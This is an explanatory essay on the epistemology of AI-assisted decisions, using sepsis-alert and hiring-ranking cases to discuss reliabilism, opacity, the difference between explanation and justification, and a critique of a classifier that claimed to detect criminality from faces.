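# Can AI systems justify the decisions they inform?

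## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI can justify a decision?

Doctors, managers and public officials act on the output of AI systems, such as risk scores, rankings and written advice. Justifying a decision means showing that it was right to take it, and most decisions rest on beliefs that also need justifying. Whether an AI system can help justify a decision or the beliefs behind it is partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It is also a question for ethics and for the professions whose members are accountable for their decisions.

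Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the first, a hospital doctor is looking after a man with a fever. Software that analyses his pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values marks him as at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor cannot see how the software reached this result. She believes it, starts antibiotics and records her reason in his notes. In the second, a manager has 140 applications for one post. Software ranks the applicants by predicted performance in the job, and one woman is ranked 112th. The manager concludes that she would do the job badly and does not invite her to interview. A week later, the applicant writes to ask why.

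Both cases run through the same four steps.

| Step | The doctor | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "High risk of sepsis" | Rank 112 of 140 |
| Belief | This patient probably has sepsis | This applicant would do the job badly |
| Decision | Start antibiotics now | No interview |
| Account | The entry in the notes; what she tells the patient | The reply to the applicant |

Justification can fail at any of them. An output can be wrong, or it can accurately predict something other than what the user wants to know. Suppose the makers of the ranking software trained it on supervisors' ratings of past employees. Rank 112 may then accurately predict what a supervisor would write about this applicant but not how well she would work. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a more extreme example. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on some 1,850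 identity photographs, and it sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an accuracy that Durán puts at about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network had picked up something real in the pictures. But the distance between a man's eyes gives nobody grounds to think him a criminal. Durán objects that an output can be technically correct without anyone being justified in believing it.

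People can form unjustified beliefs even from a sound output. Someone ranked 112th of 140 in a strong field may still be perfectly able to do the job, so the manager has concluded more than the ranking supports. A bad output can also lead to a bad belief, and then to a bad decision. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, discuss COMPAS, software that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. It gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery on his record. Ma and Valton imagine a judge who comes to believe what Borden's score indicates and gives her a longer sentence because of it.

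A justified belief can still lead to an unjustified decision. For example, a doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient has sepsis, but the patient may be allergic to the antibiotic. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss a model that predicts when a patient will die. Even if the prediction is good, someone still has to decide whether to tell the patient, given how the news may affect the rest of his life. An explanation of how the model reached its estimate does not help with that decision.

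Giving an account to others is another separate task. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. It adds that nobody can contest an unrecorded rule or input. European data protection guidance suggests that the manager's applicant is owed some of each. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses call for the categories of data behind an automated decision, how the profile was built and how it was used, along with the reasons the data are pertinent and the profile is relevant. The manager could copy the first three items from the vendor's manual, but to give the reasons he needs his own view of what the job requires.

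### When is a belief justified?

Long's *Epistemic Justification* traces the question to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks what we must add to a true belief to get knowledge. A doctor who diagnosed sepsis by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but she would lack epistemic justification, which is whatever makes it proper to believe something rather than merely guess it correctly. A belief can be justified and still be false, as when a doctor justifiably believes that a flagged patient has sepsis but the patient turns out to have something else. Practical justification, by contrast, is what makes it right to act in a certain way, given the facts, the stakes and the values involved.

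The two are harder to keep apart than these definitions suggest. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which leaves open how much is sufficient. Ma and Valton favour the view that this depends on how much is at stake. They think the belief that a patient has a 75 per cent chance of terminal cancer should rest on more tests, or more reliable ones, than the belief that he has a 75 per cent chance of flu. Their opponents, called purists, hold that only considerations bearing on a belief's truth can affect whether it is justified, so the stakes would matter to what the doctor should do but not to what she should believe. The dispute is unresolved, but if Ma and Valton are right, the same flag from an AI system might justify a belief when a mistake would lead to a blood test but not when it would lead to an operation.

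Having a justification for a belief is also different from holding the belief because of that justification. Epistemologists call the first propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows. He believes the third out of wishful thinking and makes no use of his good grounds for it, so his belief is not justified. The manager can be in the same position. Suppose the ranking is reliable and supports a low opinion of the applicant, but her surname is what convinced him. His belief is unjustified even though he had a good ground for it on his screen, and he can still cite the ranking when she writes to ask about the decision.

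A justification can also lapse when a fact, called a defeater, cancels it in one of two ways. If further tests point to a drug reaction, the doctor has evidence that her belief is false. If she learns instead that the software was reading another patient's monitor, she has no new evidence about sepsis, but she no longer has a reason to trust the flag. Philosophers disagree about whether the mix-up cancels her justification before she learns of it, as part of a broader disagreement about justification.

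### Inside the head, or outside it

Imagine two doctors in different hospitals whose mental states are identical. They have had the same training, remember the same cases, and see the same flag on the same kind of screen. The software works in one hospital, but a faulty update was installed overnight in the other and nobody has noticed.

Internalists hold that the two doctors are equally justified, because justification depends only on what is internal to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes two ways to interpret "internal". Accessibilists count what a person can become aware of by reflection, while mentalists count everything in her mental life, accessible or not. The name "mentalism" comes from *Internalism Defended*, by Feldman and Conee, who are also the leading evidentialists. Evidentialists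 hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, and on a mentalist reading both doctors have the same evidence.

Externalists deny that factors internal to the believer alone determine whether a belief is justified. They may say that only the doctor with the working software has a justified belief, and that the other has an excuse, which clears her of blame but does not justify her belief. That is a natural thing to say about the second patient, who gets antibiotics he may not need from a doctor who did nothing careless.

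The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation, which produce unjustified beliefs, also produce many false ones, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. He proposed that a belief's justification consists in the reliability of the process that caused it. He left the required degree of reliability vague, though the share of true beliefs has to be well above one half and need not reach one. When a belief comes from inference, the reasoning must be of a kind that usually leads from truths to truths, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. The doctor's belief about her patient looks like an inference of this sort. She reasons from "the software flagged him" and "its flags are usually right", so she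 must be justified in believing both premises.

A doctor might believe an unlabelled alert from a superb program she has never heard of, with no evidence that the program is reliable. Laurence BonJour put a similar problem to externalists in 1980. His character Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has the power, or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is obviously unjustified, yet simple reliabilism implies that it is justified.

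Externalists have their own cases, such as one by Amia Srinivasan in which Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist. He is, and she has unconsciously picked up on real cues, but she cannot say what they were. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is nonetheless justified and counts as knowledge. Intuitions about Nour favour externalism, while those about Norman count against it, so neither case settles the matter alone. Many externalists require something on the believer's side as well as a reliable process. Most professionals are better placed than Norman, since they usually know at least who supplied the software and that somebody tested it. In practice, much of the argument is about how much more they need to know.

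### Opacity

Users of AI typically do not know how the system arrived at its output. This condition is called opacity, and its usual definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

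The definition depends on what those elements are. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read them as the steps of a justification and distinguish two ways of failing to know them. A person may have no access to the steps, because the machine produces and discards them too fast, or may have access but be unable to check them all in the time a human being has. Someone who understands a processor's circuitry and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world" could justify every step of its execution, but nobody could do that for a large simulation. According to *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019), a scientist who stopped one midway and looked inside could neither reconstruct how it had reached that point nor predict its next states.

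Machine learning adds further kinds of opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity caused by the user's lack of technical skill, opacity caused by the sheer number of connections and weights, and opacity that no human could overcome even in principle. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even researchers with full access to a network's learning mechanism find the learning hard to understand. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes it, the features that a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. The doctor could then inspect every number behind the flag and find nothing she would recognise as a sign of sepsis.

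Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, infers from Humphreys's definition that opacity is relative to a person. His example is software that assesses loan applicants, but the point also applies to hiring. The clerk who enters the data, the manager who decides, the applicant and the inspector who checks for discrimination each need to know different things, and a list of connection weights would be useless to most of them. Zednik notes that developers usually have that list already and are often the first to ask for explanations.

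Opacity makes the question of justification pressing because it supports a sceptical argument. According to this argument, a person is justified in believing a result only if they can go through the steps that led to it. Nobody can do this with an opaque system, so nobody is justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek set out this challenge in order to answer it, and they compare it to the worry in early twentieth-century mathematics about how finite minds could establish truths about infinitely many numbers.

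Julian Newman replies that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering and that well-designed modular programs avoid it. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering hides details on purpose. Newman's reply is weaker still for machine learning because, as Zednik says, developers do not choose the values of the weights. Durán and Formanek offer a more promising reply, computational reliabilism, which holds that an output is justified if a reliable computational process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. An internalist need not accept the sceptical conclusion either. The doctor cannot reflect on the network's weights, but she can reflect on the published trials and on last month's false alarms. Whether that evidence is enough will depend on the system and on what she knows about it.

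### Two meanings of "justificatory AI"

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the phrase "justificatory AI" for research on when someone is justified in accepting an AI output, and they cite earlier papers by Ferrario and by Ramón Alvarado as part of it. They take a reliabilist view, in which a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. They extend this to people who don't use the system themselves, such as patients, managers and regulators, who are justified in accepting what a human and an AI system produce together if the interaction between the two is reliable. In the hospital case, the patient therefore has to ask whether the doctor's interaction with the software is reliable.

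Other writers want systems that come with reasons why an output is correct. "Justificatory AI" can also refer to these systems, though "justifiable AI" is the more common term. According to a survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and may or may not do so by explaining how it was made. Babic and colleagues want decisions to rest on normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of them, but leave open whether a machine should ever supply these reasons. In *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* (2024), Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández use the similar phrase "justificatory explanations" differently, for documents that record how key concepts drove the design of a system.

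A system can do well in one sense of "justificatory AI" and badly in the other. On Ferrario and colleagues' account, a sepsis alarm that only shows a red light may justify a doctor's belief if it has proved reliable in many wards, even though it gives her no reasons. Hiring software that writes a fluent paragraph about each applicant's strengths and gaps gives plenty of reasons, but it may rank applicants no better than chance.

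## How does a prediction differ from an explanation and from a reason?

A colleague sees the red flag beside the patient's name and asks the doctor why it is there. The question could be causal (what made the software flag him?), evidential (what shows that he has sepsis?) or practical (what makes it right to give him antibiotics?). A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another.

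Suppose the patient's temperature is 39.2 degrees, his pulse is fast and his blood pressure is low. His lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is twice the normal level. The causal explanation for the alarm is that the software combined these figures using weights learned from past patients' records, and the result passed the hospital's threshold for the alarm. Some of the causes may have little to do with the man's illness. For example, if past patients often turned out to have sepsis when a nurse had ordered a blood culture, a nurse's order this morning may have raised his score.

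The evidential question is about the patient. Low blood pressure and raised lactate in a man with a fever are signs of sepsis, regardless of how the software used them. The doctor can also cite as evidence that the software is usually right, though that evidence comes from other patients.

To answer the practical question, she would say that sepsis can kill within hours, that most people tolerate antibiotics well, and that this man has no allergy and wants to be treated. This can be a good answer even when the evidence of sepsis is weak, so a doctor who thinks the chance is one in three may be right to start antibiotics. Even a doctor who is certain of sepsis may be right to withhold them from a dying man who has refused further treatment.

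### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action whether or not anyone acts on them, from motivating reasons, the considerations on which people act. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he knew his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

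Babic and colleagues hold that explaining a decision means giving the motivating reason for it. Nobody can do this for a complex model. In their view, post hoc methods, which approximate the model afterwards, merely rationalise its output. To justify a decision, people need only normative reasons, which they can look for without examining how the model works. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a system they do not understand if it is reliable and justifiable. People already trust paracetamol, although nobody fully knows how it works.

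Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with American appeal courts. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, and does not investigate whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. They reason the same way about Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th of 100 in a queue for kidneys. The reasons that matter are how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it. If the first 50 places all went to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the rest to black patients in their twenties in good health, including Tom, they find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. A critic could make that case without knowing how the algorithm works.

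The term "motivating reason" is awkward for software because Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causes but also say that machines generally have no readily discernible motivations. If causes are enough, people can completely explain some models, such as one that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index. Babic and colleagues favour such simple models where they work, so their argument concerns complex models rather than AI systems in general.

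The analogy also has a gap, because a trial judge writes her own opinion, while someone else has to write the reasons for a kidney algorithm's ranking, perhaps the hospital that wants to defend the result. Babic and colleagues admit that people can invent justifications, but reply that even an invented reason gives critics something to attack. But a sound reason found afterwards may fit the case only by luck. Suppose the algorithm placed Tom low because of his postcode, and he also happens to have a poor chance of surviving surgery. His chance of survival may justify his place, but the next patient from the same postcode may be fit for surgery and still end up near the bottom.

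Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, suggests a standard that would catch this. He thinks people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified by using an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, like those we give for each other's actions, as long as the explanation matches the system's behaviour. The explanation "It puts patients with poor chances of survival lower" would fail that standard once someone compared it with how the algorithm ranked other patients.

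Another difficulty is deciding how much each reason should count. The philosopher Scott Robbins has argued that if we already know which considerations are acceptable in a decision, we don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores without knowing which combination of the two picks out the most talented students. They are right, but the weights then come from the model. A list of acceptable considerations would not show that Tom belongs in 57th place rather than 40th, so his hospital would also have to defend the pattern of outcomes across many patients.

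Even if justifications can supply normative reasons where explanations cannot supply motivating ones, Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justification, because the facts used to train a model cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt. On their view, there can be good reasons for a system's decision, but people have to find and defend them.

These are mostly reasons for acting. A justification for Tom's place in the queue does not show that any prediction about him is true, so Babic and colleagues also ask for reliability. An earlier Schwartz Reisman Institute report, *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, covered a 2022 panel that included Babic. It said that doctors and patients want to know that a model is well tested and reliable, and it equated this with knowing that the model's decisions are justified.

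### Reasons the user cannot recognise

Suppose the screen shows the patient's lactate level next to the flag. A junior doctor who has forgotten what lactate is sees the number and starts antibiotics. Babic and colleagues follow Derek Parfit in treating normative reasons as objective and external to the agent, so the raised lactate counts in favour of the treatment whatever the doctor knows. But he does not act on that reason, because he does not know it is one. Like Arthur, who had good grounds for his belief, he does not use the grounds he has.

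He need not understand the biochemistry, as long as he has learned from a competent teacher that high lactate is a warning sign. But unlike a specialist, he would not know when to disregard the warning. A seizure can also raise lactate, for example, so a high reading means much less if the patient had a seizure an hour ago.

A normative reason that a user cannot recognise can therefore make a decision right without justifying the user in taking it. He may still be justified in some other way. For example, if the hospital's protocol requires junior staff to treat every flagged patient, and he knows that experts wrote it, the protocol is his reason. Babic and colleagues could accept this, since they are mainly concerned with what society owes to people like Tom. The distinction matters more to the doctor who signs the notes and may have to defend them.

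### From rules to learned models

The causal question was much easier to answer for the software's predecessors. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections using rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and could display the rules it had applied. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes the first generation of explainable systems as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words.

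The trace accurately recorded how MYCIN had reached its advice, but the advice was only as good as the rules. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) recounts that William Clancey questioned in 1983 whether such rules were suitable for teaching. A rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children shows the problem. A student who sees the rule in a trace learns why the program rejected the drug, but not that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. Without knowing this, she cannot judge whether to make an exception for a child with a dangerous infection and no good alternative.

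A trace did help an expert, who could find a rule she thought was wrong and reject the conclusion that depended on it. Doctors can't check a learned model this way, because a single weight doesn't correspond to a medical claim they could dispute. One response was to leave the model opaque and have it produce words or symbols along with its output, so that users could relate the result to features of the case. Besold and Uckelman call such a model a "communicating black box". The words might point a doctor to good evidence without showing how the model reached its result.

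Researchers have used "explanation" for all of this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) lists justifying the behaviour of autonomous agents and debugging models among the applications of explanation, though a programmer looking for a bug needs to know what caused a decision and need not care whether it was a good one. *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) surveys the two subjects together. Mueller and colleagues also report a distinction by the computer scientist Ed Felten between complexity, where a layperson cannot follow the algorithm, and injustice, where people understand how it works but want to know how it fits a legal or moral code. A better description of the algorithm might help with complexity but would not answer the complaint of injustice.

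Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, used knowledge of the subject matter to generate justifications in ordinary language for people with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, these justifications helped people decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate. This is a useful test of whether a justification gives people evidence for believing a prediction, but it doesn't show whether anyone should act on the prediction.

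### Explaining to whom?

Besold and Uckelman argue that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. They use the example "Why is that car red?" One could answer that it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, or that the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three answers may be true, but the first suits a physics lesson, while the third suits someone who knows that the car's owner dislikes red.

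On their account, a reason explains something to a person if it is relevant to her purpose in asking, lets her act in a more informed way and is at least roughly true. They therefore require an AI system's explanation to be one the user can understand and use, to be sufficiently accurate, to be sufficiently truthful, and to satisfy her desire to know. So no single answer is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone. For example, "Raised lactate and falling blood pressure" may explain the flag to a specialist but not to the patient's son.

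The requirement that users be satisfied is the least convincing, because people can be satisfied with a bad explanation. Besold and Uckelman recognise this danger in their example of someone who believes that Zeus causes thunder. He can act on that belief, perhaps by making a sacrifice, but they deny that it is a good explanation because it is too far from the truth. They set aside the question of how much truth is enough, which a doctor would need to answer before relying on a simplified explanation of the software.

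Their view also works better for explanation than for justification. If antibiotics are right for this patient, they are right whether the doctor is talking to a specialist or to the patient's son. Her audience affects which reasons she should mention and how she should explain them, but it cannot make a bad reason for treatment good.

### Justifying the design

Casacuberta and colleagues examine decisions that developers make long before a system produces any output to explain. They imagine an app that records snoring and warns of health risks, whose developers must decide what they mean by health. The developers might follow the philosopher Christopher Boorse, who defines health as normal biological functioning, judged statistically against people of the same age and sex. They would then need mostly medical data. Or they might define health as a person's real ability to do the basic things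 that make up a life with dignity. They would then need to ask about users' goals, feelings and way of life, which is much more sensitive information. The app could give different advice about the same snoring depending on which definition they chose.

Even a perfect account of the app's calculations would not show that its makers had chosen between these ideas. The documents that Casacuberta and colleagues want would therefore record the choice and the team's reasons for it, so that readers can see those reasons even if they disagree with them. For instance, a team building cameras to detect criminal intent from the way people walk would have to say what connects gait to crime, and a reviewer might reject the whole project at that point.

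Like Babic and colleagues, they accept that the reasons a team gives may not be the ones that led to its choice. They think the team can still use reasons given afterwards to test whether others could accept an intuitive choice. But a well-justified design does not show that this user's snoring is dangerous, or even that the app is accurate.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, try to justify a system's individual decisions by justifying its design. Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The public would learn what the system is for, how its makers turned that aim into something measurable, how well it performs and whether the stadium applies it to everyone in the same way. The makers might disclose that they treated missing a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and security experts could then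 object.

Loi and colleagues argue that if the aims and trade-offs are justified and the stadium applies the system consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a false match. They draw on John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. Consistency matters because exceptions can undermine a fair procedure. If a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery, it cannot make an exception for the head physician's son.

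On this view, an innocent fan whom the guards turn away has been unlucky but not wronged. That is plausible if he only misses a game, but the same error rate would not justify putting him in prison. A fair procedure also doesn't justify the guards in believing that he is a terrorist. To justify that belief, they would need to know how often the system's matches are correct.

### Is a bare prediction a reason?

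A nurse who reads 39.2 degrees on a thermometer has a reason to believe the patient has a fever, even though the reading does not explain the fever and she may not know how the thermometer works. The reading is a reason because working thermometers seldom show 39.2 unless the patient is about that hot, and she has grounds for believing this. Software that flags a patient for sepsis without an explanation can give a doctor a reason in the same way. The flag is evidence of sepsis if the software flags a larger share of patients with sepsis than of patients without it, and the doctor can rely on the flag if she has grounds for believing that it does.

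Besold and Uckelman discuss a bank that tells a customer it refused him a loan because "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". They say this may be a reason why the bank refused but usually does not explain the refusal, any more than "Because I said so" explains to a child why she cannot have more sweets. The sepsis flag can be evidence about the patient, because he either has sepsis or does not, whatever the software does. The "no" is a decision, and on its own it gives the customer no reason to think the decision was correct. A prediction that he would fail to repay could be evidence about whether he would. The manager's ranking may be evidence of how a supervisor would rate the applicant. But if the firm simply interviews the top 20, the ranking also determines who gets an interview, and an applicant told "you were 112th" learns only how the firm applied its rule.

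A thermometer reading gives the doctor a new fact, while even a good flag comes from figures she may already have considered. If she decides from the chart that sepsis is likely, and the flag then makes her more confident, she may be counting the same evidence twice. The flag can still help, because the software may weigh the figures better than she does or detect a pattern she has missed, but she can't tell from a red light whether it has done either. If the nurse's order for a blood culture raised the score, the flag may partly reflect the staff's own suspicion.

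A system that gives reasons can make this easier. If the screen shows that the man's lactate has doubled since the morning, the doctor can check the figure in his chart and consider what it means given his history. Her belief then depends less on the software. If the screen instead says "Overall pattern consistent with sepsis", she can only accept or reject it, as she can the red light. Both predictions and reasons can therefore support belief, but a stated reason adds most when the user can assess it without relying on the system.

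The lactate level would be evidence of sepsis even if the software had not used it to produce the flag, but the doctor would then be wrong to treat it as an explanation of how the software works. She should also ask how the software selects the findings it displays. If it shows only findings that support the flag, it could find some for almost any feverish patient, and she would have to check the chart for findings that count against sepsis.

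## Can a reliable system justify belief if nobody can see how it works?

A doctor who sees only a red light from the software has no reasons to assess. Her belief can still be justified if reliability is enough for justification, as computational reliabilism holds. Durán and Formanek adapted the theory from Goldman's process reliabilism in 2018. In their version, a belief about the results of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation.

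Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with espresso. A good cup may come from a reliable machine or, by luck, from an unreliable one, and the two cups may taste the same. But the owner of the reliable machine is more likely to get a good cup tomorrow. Similarly, after a reliable simulation gives a true result, its next result is more likely to be true than the next result from a bad simulation that was right by luck.

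Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. They imagine a program called "dose-AI" that calculates chemotherapy doses. They hold that staff who cannot see how it arrives at a dose are justified in trusting the dose because a reliable algorithm produced it. In the final version of his chapter, published in 2026, Durán widened the theory to algorithms in general. He holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. By "system" he means the program together with the ways people specify, code, use and maintain it.

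The words "only if" are new and cause a problem. Suppose faulty software flags a patient for sepsis, and the doctor then confirms the diagnosis with her own tests. The definition, read strictly, implies that she is not justified in believing the flag, although her tests plainly justify her. The definition is more plausible if it applies only to beliefs based solely on the output.

### A propensity and not a tally

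Durán defines a system's reliability as its propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. He follows the philosopher William Alston, who calls a method reliable if it would usually give good results over such a range. Durán does not equate reliability with a track record, because a program that has been right about its first 20 patients may have been lucky, and a well-built program that no hospital has used yet may still be reliable.

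The range matters because a system can do well in one place and badly in another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement. This suggests that a hospital in Copenhagen could not simply rely on results from New York, although the disagreement does not prove that the program was wrong.

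The theory tolerates some false outputs, although rare but grave errors raise a separate problem. A harder practical problem is that nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators.

### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán and Formanek's 2018 paper on simulations lists four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation checks that the model fits the world. In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. The paper describes a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and their contacts and one that represented linked populations. If such different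 models predict the same outbreak, the prediction is less likely to result from the particular design of either one. Agreement is less reassuring in machine learning, where two networks may agree because they learned from the same faulty records.

Durán now sorts indicators into three types. The first type concerns technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases. If a program predicts how a disease will progress, for instance, developers can validate its predictions against the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Bad engineering counts against a system. For example, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing harm.

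The second type concerns how well a system fits with scientific knowledge. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible COVID-19 treatment. It used a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, and researchers could see that baricitinib acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán then imagines a twin system that proposes a drug from patterns in the data alone. He calls this "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks researchers should not believe its proposal until they have connected it to what they know about the disease and tested the drug in clinical trials.

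The third type concerns scrutiny by other people. After the baricitinib announcement, a researcher named Favalli objected that the drug could also weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with already impaired immune systems. The team's leader, Richardson, largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. The debate helped settle which patients the output was acceptable for, which no measure of the system's accuracy had done.

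Scrutiny can also reveal that users have misunderstood an accurate output. Durán discusses a network that scored pneumonia patients by risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. But doctors tend to assume that such a score compares patients who get the same care, and the asthma patients had received different care. A doctor who sent them home because of the score would have taken away the care that had kept their risk low.

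### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main test case is the network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016) reprint their original paper with a reply to its critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, including 1,126 of supposed non-criminals collected from the internet. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and the pictures of the rest came from a city police department.

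The network classified 89.51 per cent of the faces correctly and had an AUC of 0.954. Durán's figure of about 95 per cent comes from mistaking the AUC for accuracy. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. The curve plots how many criminals a classifier catches against how many other people it wrongly flags as its threshold changes. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and one that ranks every criminal above every non-criminal has an AUC of 1.

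Suppose a classifier gives two criminals scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-criminals scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The criminal has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a criminal and a non-criminal, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy depends on the threshold. If everyone above 0.5 counts as a criminal, the classifier is right about four of the five people. If the threshold is 0.1, it is right about only two, but the AUC is still 0.83. Accuracy also depends on the mix of people in the sample. Someone who called every man in Wu and Zhang's sample a non-criminal would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

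Wu and Zhang reasonably infer from the fall to 48 per cent with random labels that their original result was not due to overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training sample that do not hold for new cases. They also infer that only an intrinsic difference between the two groups can explain the result. This does not follow, because random labels would also have hidden a difference in where the pictures came from. Once about half of the police pictures are labelled "non-criminal", a network can no longer use the source to predict the label.

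In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) worry mainly about the sources of the pictures. Every "criminal" picture came from the authorities and every other picture came from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would have let the network succeed without learning anything about criminals. They find the same flaw in a later study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97 per cent accuracy. Its "criminal" pictures were all digitised prints of police mugshots, while its "non-criminal" pictures were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras and saved in a different file format.

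Wu and Zhang had foreseen part of this problem. They cropped the pictures to the face, evened out the brightness and removed traces of compression. When they also added visible noise to mask any marks left by particular cameras, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88 per cent, still well above 61. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost between two and about six percentage points. Camera marks are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

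But facial expression also moves the corners of the mouth. Organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites, while the criminals' pictures were government identity portraits. Wu and Zhang report that their Chinese colleagues found typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. They concede that they did not control for such faint expressions or for social class, and they expect the classifiers would do worse if they controlled for class.

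It is also unclear what a correct label would be. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man taken before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Labelling him a criminal in all five implies that some people are born criminals and look it, while doing so only in the later ones implies that an intention, an act or a court's verdict changes a man's face. Laws also vary, so a marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state but not in another.

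Even if the labels and pictures were sound, most of the men the network flagged would be innocent. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves to argue against using their method in practice. They assume that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and they take China's crime rate of 0.36 per cent as the share of men who are criminals. Out of 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals, along with nearly 7,000 innocent men. Only about 4.4 per cent of the men it flagged would be criminals.

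### Why Durán rejects the score

Durán would reject the score however accurate the network was, so his argument does not depend on these flaws. One of his reasons is that developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. He also points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens made good predictions even though it was wrong about how the planets move.

Durán also argues, less convincingly, that it would be circular to justify the network's outputs by its score, because the score depends on the same internal functions that produced the outputs. But the score is an AUC, which compares outputs with labels that people assigned beforehand, and anyone can calculate it without looking inside the network. The problem with this score is the bad labels and photographs.

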